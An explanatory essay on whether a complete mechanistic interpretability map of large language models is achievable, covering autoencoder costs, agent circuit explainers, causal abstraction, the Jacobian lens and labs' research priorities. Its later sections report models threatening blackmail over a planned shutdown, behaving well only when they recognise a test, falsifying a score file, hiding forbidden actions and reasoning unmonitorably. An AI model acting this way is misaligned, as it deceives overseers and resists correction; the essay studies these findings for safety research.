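At a rental price of $3 an hour, one training run would cost about $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger. The larger model is about four times the size but needs 18 times the computation, because its run has more features, text and layers.

Cross-layer transcoders need many more weights for deeper models because each feature has a separate output vector for every MLP layer it can write to. With equal numbers of features per layer, a 93-layer model like Kimi K3 needs 4,371 blocks of output weights, compared with 93 for ordinary transcoders. With 100,000 features per layer, the 4,371 blocks would hold about 3.1 trillion numbers, more than the 2.8 trillion parameters Moonshot AI reports for Kimi K3 itself.

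Google DeepMind has published the largest open collections of these tools. The original, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. It covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Training the autoencoders took more than 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

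It also took about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk space, because the team saved the models' activations. Saving the activations for 8 billion tokens at one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, with 3,584 numbers per token and 4 bytes per number. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model to regenerate them.

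The second release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the release announcement, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. In the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe using code that skips inactive features. This makes the arithmetic for multi-layer tools grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, though the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

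### Writing and scoring the descriptions

One person spending five minutes on each of the 30 million features in the first Gemma Scope would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years, to describe them all. Automation makes this affordable. If a language model could describe a neuron for one cent, describing all of Kimi K3's neurons would cost about $2.5 million. Goodfire already uses agents to write neuron descriptions, so the harder problem is telling which descriptions are right.

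McDougall and colleagues score labels with a detection test much like Goodfire's, in which a language model uses the label to sort a shuffled list of texts. Features that were active less often tended to score slightly higher. The score doesn't measure how a feature affects the rest of the model.

Another way to save labour is to identify which parts are worth studying. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated each head's table of attention weights as an image. They trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches of these images, which came from three StarCoder2 programming models with 720 to 1,920 heads each. Training took less than 100 GPU hours. The vision model also worked on StarCoder2 models it hadn't been trained on, with only a modest loss of accuracy.

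Katzy and colleagues could predict from the patterns alone whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly, with an accuracy of 55 to 70 per cent depending on the task. Switching off selected heads improved the completions, but switching off too many made performance collapse. The method takes little computation to choose heads for closer study, but researchers still have to work out what those heads do.

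### AI agents as circuit researchers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured how often agents get this right. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the correct role of each of the 163 components was known. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role, then writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal. If the test refutes it, the agent tries again, up to three times. Four language models took turns running the agent:

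| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components put in the right category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The description scores are more informative because there were only five categories, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The best description score was only slightly above 0.5, the score for a partly correct description.

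The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code ran reliably but often tested only part of the proposal. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude the same tools without the fixed procedure, it intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases. In four of the others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model.

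They also tried the agent on a ten-component circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often described signals that only correlate with the answer as causes of it. Newer models have replaced all of these, so current error rates are probably lower.

Even with a low error rate, a large map is likely to contain a mistake. If each description had a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 156 for GPT-2 small were right would be only 21 per cent.

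Researchers lack reliable reference answers for circuits in ordinary models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares an agent's component descriptions with those in six published circuit studies. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, needed an average of 14.2 tool calls per component but did no better overall than the same model answering immediately from a fixed set of results. Some of the published labels were doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

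The paper therefore proposes a test that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how much the predictions change after a swap. One swap exchanges the weights that control where the heads look, and the other exchanges the weights that control what they move. A good grouping of heads has small distances within groups and large ones between them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human researchers' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, and random ones −0.28 to −0.18. The agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The test checks which heads belong together, but not whether the description of a group is right. It also compares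 every pair, and Kimi K3's heads form about 40 million pairs.

### Keeping a map up to date

According to Raschka, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and those of K3.1 Pro came out 100 days later. The attention mechanism changed in 24 layers, which had held 2,304 of K3's 8,928 heads. Researchers would have to redo any descriptions of those heads, and any further training could change the rest of the model as well.

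Feature dictionaries can remain usable after modest changes to a model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries for the base models and trained them further on conversations. They cite earlier work at DeepMind in which most features didn't need replacing after this kind of change.

Many dictionaries also remain usable after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs less compute to run. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an existing autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 per cent of the variation in the original model's activations unexplained. The figure rose to 2.4 per cent after the pruning method Wanda removed half of the weights, and to 7.7 per cent after a simpler method removed half. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports similar results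 for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and concludes that retraining the autoencoders may be unnecessary.

Larger changes are harder to follow. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares dictionaries for the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M at 32 points during training. A dictionary made for the finished model failed on early versions. Separate dictionaries could reconstruct each version, but feature 500 in one dictionary had no fixed relation to feature 500 in another. Training one dictionary on all versions kept the numbering consistent but needed extra parameters for each version.

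Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same model may produce different concepts, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for transcoders. Someone comparing maps of two model versions could mistake such differences for changes in the model.

The pruning results mostly concern how well old features reconstruct the new activations. A feature can still reconstruct them well after later layers have started to use it differently. Researchers who reuse a dictionary therefore don't have to train a new one, but they would still have to recheck the old circuits.

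## Whether a complete map would explain how a model thinks

People who ask how a model thinks usually want to know things like what it took a question to mean, which facts it relied on, or whether it was trying to mislead them. Several arguments suggest that even a complete and correct map of Kimi K3 would not answer these questions.

### An explanation as long as the model

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of easily understood code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's millions of weights hold everything it has learned about those objects, but there may be no short way to describe them.

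Their argument depends on the premises that people understand something only through a description short enough to work with, and that much of what a network learns is too irregular for any short description to capture. For example, knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Peru.

Rough numbers support the second premise. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small could hold 31 megabytes, about the text of 50 novels. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 could hold 700 gigabytes, or more than a million novels. Real models may store less, but an account that predicts every answer has to include the facts they do store.

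A complete map could be too large to read in full and still explain how a model works, because a mechanism can be simple even when its contents are not. Someone can understand how a telephone directory works without memorising the numbers. Similarly, the rule for an induction head fits in a sentence, although its full matching table is far too large to read. A map could explain how the model looks up facts and leave the facts themselves in an index. Engineers already work this way with operating systems, which nobody knows in full.

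This reply works well for questions about one behaviour but less well for questions about the whole model, such as whether it would ever deceive its users, because the answer might depend on an entry that nobody has looked up. It also assumes that the mechanisms can be described briefly once the facts are set aside, which nobody has shown. For Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, even an account with a noticeable loss of accuracy was much larger than the model. Gross and colleagues' proofs likewise gave weaker guarantees as they got shorter.

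Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should pay more attention to how brains develop and learn. Studying how a language model learns is not enough to explain it, because two training runs of the same code can produce models that behave differently. Someone still has to examine the trained model.

### A chip and a worm

Neuroscientists have studied some systems whose wiring they know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers. Enthusiasts had reconstructed the chip's wiring from photographs, so they could record all 3,510 transistors in the simulation at every moment.

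Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours, switched off each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, for 1,560 all three games failed, and the remaining 385 each mattered for only one or two games. A transistor whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong performs a small part of some general operation, such as addition, that the other games happen not to need, so a neuroscientist who called it "the Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. Similarly, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small looked like a specialist in names until McDougall and colleagues studied it on ordinary text.

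Jonas and Kording also tried other methods, including correlations between transistors. They found plenty of structure in the data but not the chip's known organisation, which includes registers and an arithmetic unit. If such methods fail on a simple chip with perfect data, they could also fail on a language model.

However, the wiring does contain a good explanation of how the chip works. Anyone who knows how transistors form logic gates can group the transistors into gates, the gates into adders, and so on. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against lists of labels and ablation results than against a complete map, which would have to include those groupings. Interpretability researchers can also copy a signal from one run into another and check their methods on models compiled from known programs, neither of which Jonas and Kording did.

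The comparison also understates how hard a language model is to understand. Engineers designed the 6502 in modules because people had to build it and find its faults. Ordinary training doesn't push a model toward a modular design, so the model may have no equally tidy groupings to find.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, which showed about 5,000 chemical synapses. Forty years later, biologists can explain some of the worm's reflexes but not its behaviour as a whole. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

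The worm's wiring diagram mostly doesn't show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, but a model's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, and no hidden chemistry changes the result. The worm is therefore weak evidence that a complete map of a model would fail to explain how it thinks. But researchers have always had the complete weights of open models and still can't explain most of what those models do, so missing data is not their main problem.

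### Beliefs and plans

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing system needs explanation at three levels: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Statements about heads and neurons belong mostly to the lowest level, while a statement such as "the model believes that this is a test" belongs to a higher one. Two models could both have this belief and use different heads for it, just as two phones can run the same app on different chips. A correct description of every head might not include the belief at all.

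Researchers can test a high-level description of a network against its parts. Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. To test this with the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), a researcher runs the network on the first input, but replaces the activity in the place that supposedly holds $S$ with the activity from the same place when the network runs on the second input, for which $S$ is 9. If the proposal is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12.

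The score is the share of input pairs on which the network and the proposed algorithm agree:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)=A_{S\leftarrow S(s)}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the input the network runs on, and $s$ is the input that supplies the replacement. $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and $Z$ is the part of the network matched with $S$. $Z$ can be a set of directions spread over many neurons, and later versions of the method learn these directions by training.

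In *Interpretability at Scale*, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2023) used such a version on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price fell between two limits and found internal states that matched two yes-or-no variables: whether the price was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper limit.

Causal abstraction can therefore connect the levels, but it requires a precise hypothesis to test. Researchers can easily write an algorithm for checking a price, but nobody has a comparably exact algorithm for wanting to avoid a shutdown, and a map of the heads would not provide one.

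The translation between levels also has to be simple. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. They matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect-object task with perfect scores, even though those models can't do the task. A high score is informative only if researchers restrict the translation beforehand, for example to fixed directions in the activations.

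### Reasoning that continues outside the network

A map of heads and MLP layers covers a single forward pass, which produces one token. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. As agents, they also run programs, read the results and save notes to files. Part of what determines their next step is in the text or in a file. Similarly, someone who understood the 6502 chip perfectly still wouldn't know the rules of Donkey Kong, because those are in the game's program.

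In principle, a complete map can handle text generated over many passes, because it covers every input and each pass's input can be read. One could apply the map to the first pass, add the chosen token and any tool results to the text, and repeat. The map would also cover the keys and values stored from earlier tokens, since they are internal to the model.

Small errors compound over a long transcript. If an account predicts each token correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it has a 37 per cent chance of predicting 1,000 tokens in a row and about a two-in-a-billion chance of predicting 20,000. An explanation needs to identify the steps at which a different choice would have changed the outcome, even if it gets some words wrong. Those steps depend on the whole transcript, and researchers may find them more easily by editing the text and rerunning the model than by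 examining heads.

Reading the transcript isn't enough either, because models can reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's best-known attempt to read this unwritten reasoning is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model could talk about, even if it doesn't, rather than mapping the model's parts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the words the model produces at that position and later ones.

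For each layer $\ell$, they average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final vector at the same or a later position. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, $J_\ell$ would be a table of 768 by 768 numbers. Multiplying the residual stream by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this internal state tends to make the model say.

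A state might lead to the word "Paris" in one prompt for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging mostly removes such effects, leaving states that favour "Paris" in many contexts. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to the middle layers. This in effect assumes that $J_\ell$ changes nothing, which works well only near the end of the model.

Each token now has a direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

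To test whether the model uses these directions, researchers swap one concept for another. Suppose the "spider" and "ant" directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the activation measures 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant". The swap changes these values to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this experiment on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it partway through the layers. After the swap, the model answers 6 instead of 8.

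The answer 6 is better evidence than the answer "ant" would have been. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so adding the "ant" direction should make "ant" more likely. Answering 6 requires a further step that uses the new concept. Similarly, when they exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency, all four answers changed to the correct ones for China.

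Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether the J-space is special, or whether any representation of a concept would do. They recorded the model's average internal response to each concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped in a different item, rescaling every change to the same size:

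| What the researchers swapped | How often the new item reached the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside | 5% |
| The part outside, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% |

Anthropic reports that when it removed the most active J-space contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and found facts in passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Because so many abilities survived, general damage is an unlikely explanation. In another test, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

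The J-space therefore seems to hold intermediate steps that the model can use for many purposes, while much routine language processing happens elsewhere. The researchers compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared channel in the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of this theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, during which Anthropic revised the work partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and they note that the brain's workspace relies on recurrent loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks.

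The lens has been useful for testing safety. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It never attempts blackmail, but the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which the researchers could establish without knowing which heads were involved.

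The strongest support for this level of description may come from a training experiment. If the model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its ethics. The model then behaved less dishonestly on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space during those tasks. Removing these words largely reversed the improvement.

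These explanations are still limited. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Even readable words need interpretation. For example, "realistic" appeared while Claude Opus 4.6 was deciding to falsify a score file, and Anthropic takes it as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the fake data look plausible. The researchers also do not know what determines which concepts enter the J-space. A map of the components could help to answer that, so the two kinds of explanation complement each other.

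Other researchers have since checked and refined the tool. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their version groups similar activations, averages each group separately and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

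*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) goes further and produces whole descriptions of activations. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

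This training doesn't require the text to be true or readable, so the team checked its case studies by other methods. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and that the describing model may describe thoughts that weren't there. A component-level explanation at least gives researchers a way to investigate such doubts.

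### The hope for an MRI of AI

The claim that nobody will ever complete a useful map is easy to confuse with the claim that researchers can do more good with different work. The second claim could be true even if a useful map were certain to be completed eventually.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the hopeful view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025. He wanted the equivalent of a precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and said he would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

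This target is less demanding than a complete map, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain how the patient thinks. Amodei also acknowledged that full coverage was far away. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and the circuits probably numbered in the millions. Amodei wrote that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge to reduce risks. His main worry was that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

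Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott were much more sceptical in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). Their main argument, which resembles Lillicrap and Kording's, is that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point to a decade of methods that looked promising and then disappointed. They recommend working from the top down, by finding the overall patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty and using them to monitor or control a model.

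Their first argument is about what is possible, and the earlier reply applies here too, that a mechanism can be simpler than the facts it handles. The poor record reflects the methods people have tried, so it is a better reason to change priorities than to declare the goal impossible. The success of the Jacobian lens supports their preference for higher-level descriptions. However, a search for chosen concepts can miss ones that nobody thought of, which tools that list whatever they find may catch.

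### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

By September 2025, Nanda had also given up on the most ambitious version of the goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him about the race to read AI minds for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said Nanda thought this vision was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

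That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained their change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach". They blame superposition, especially across layers, and self-repair, which makes the results of ablations hard to interpret. They add that agents using tools over many turns make the algorithms even more complicated. They see no sign that models designed to be interpretable are becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems. But they say they can't rule out success with more time and investment.

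Much of the case rests on the team's own work with sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first six months, the team mainly tried to improve how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations for a given number of active features. Better scores didn't show whether the features were useful, and some error always remained. The team then switched to practical tests, which it calls proxy tasks:

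- The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one trained directly on activations. This was mostly false.
- Autoencoders also gave poor results for "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge from a model.
- They were useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. They helped to uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model, as well as features for whether a model knows about a person or thing.

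These results show that simpler tools often do better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. They are less informative about complete maps, because a flawed set of features could fail to detect a concept even if a better decomposition exists.

The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent on tests for misaligned behaviour, researchers suspected that it had recognised the tests. They took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that the researchers did this without near-complete understanding of the model. Partial understanding can therefore be enough for one safety problem, but proving that a model has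 no other hidden tendencies would take much more.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that ambitious reverse engineering should continue as "one bet among several". They are advising the next researcher choosing a project, and they assume that work should pay off within about ten years. *Reverse engineering*, an overview of the field, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, so even a few teams make a noticeable difference when they change direction.

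Critics object to judging all research this way. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories, especially before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that if interpretability must beat methods that never look inside the model, only projects that improve a score will survive, whether or not they produce understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring a researcher to predict what an intervention will do. The team also allows research driven by curiosity, with a check after about two weeks. A complete map could hardly show results that quickly, so the disagreement is partly about how long to fund work that has no practical benefit yet.

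### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey writes that its interpretability team had mainly tried to fully understand models' mechanisms by breaking the models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to describe how models think at "different levels of abstraction", as the Jacobian lens does.

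As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what the models write. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that inspect activations directly could catch problems that written reasoning doesn't show, but they need to be tested and deployed now.

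AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision. They need to explain one incident, and a general account of every component would probably come too late to help. Finally, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so researchers need to understand why a model that learns good behaviour in one context may not show it in another.

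None of these reasons implies that a complete map is impossible. They would apply even if the older research were going well, though a team close to its goal would presumably have found it harder to leave that research. The decision is therefore some evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect a full account soon, but much weaker evidence that one can't exist.

### Goodfire's case for optimism

By contrast, Cammarata of Goodfire writes that the prospects for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than once feared, because networks' own neurons turn out to be mostly readable. If so, much of the pessimism comes from a mistake. Researchers decided that networks were tangled, trained second models to untangle them, and then ran into the second models' errors. Cammarata proposes returning to the network itself and having large numbers of AI agents run experiments on its neurons and circuits.

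Part of the case is a reinterpretation of a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in an image network in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, and the example helped persuade the field that superposition was real. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. Cammarata has retrained the network with modern improvements and calls the result the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand".

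This is a serious answer to one of DeepMind's reasons for pessimism, the difficulty of superposition, but it does less to answer the others. Readable neurons don't prevent self-repair or shorten an agent's transcript, and a full list of their descriptions would still be too long for anyone to read. testingthewaters adds that the leading laboratories keep their architectures secret, so nobody outside them knows whether the results apply to their models.
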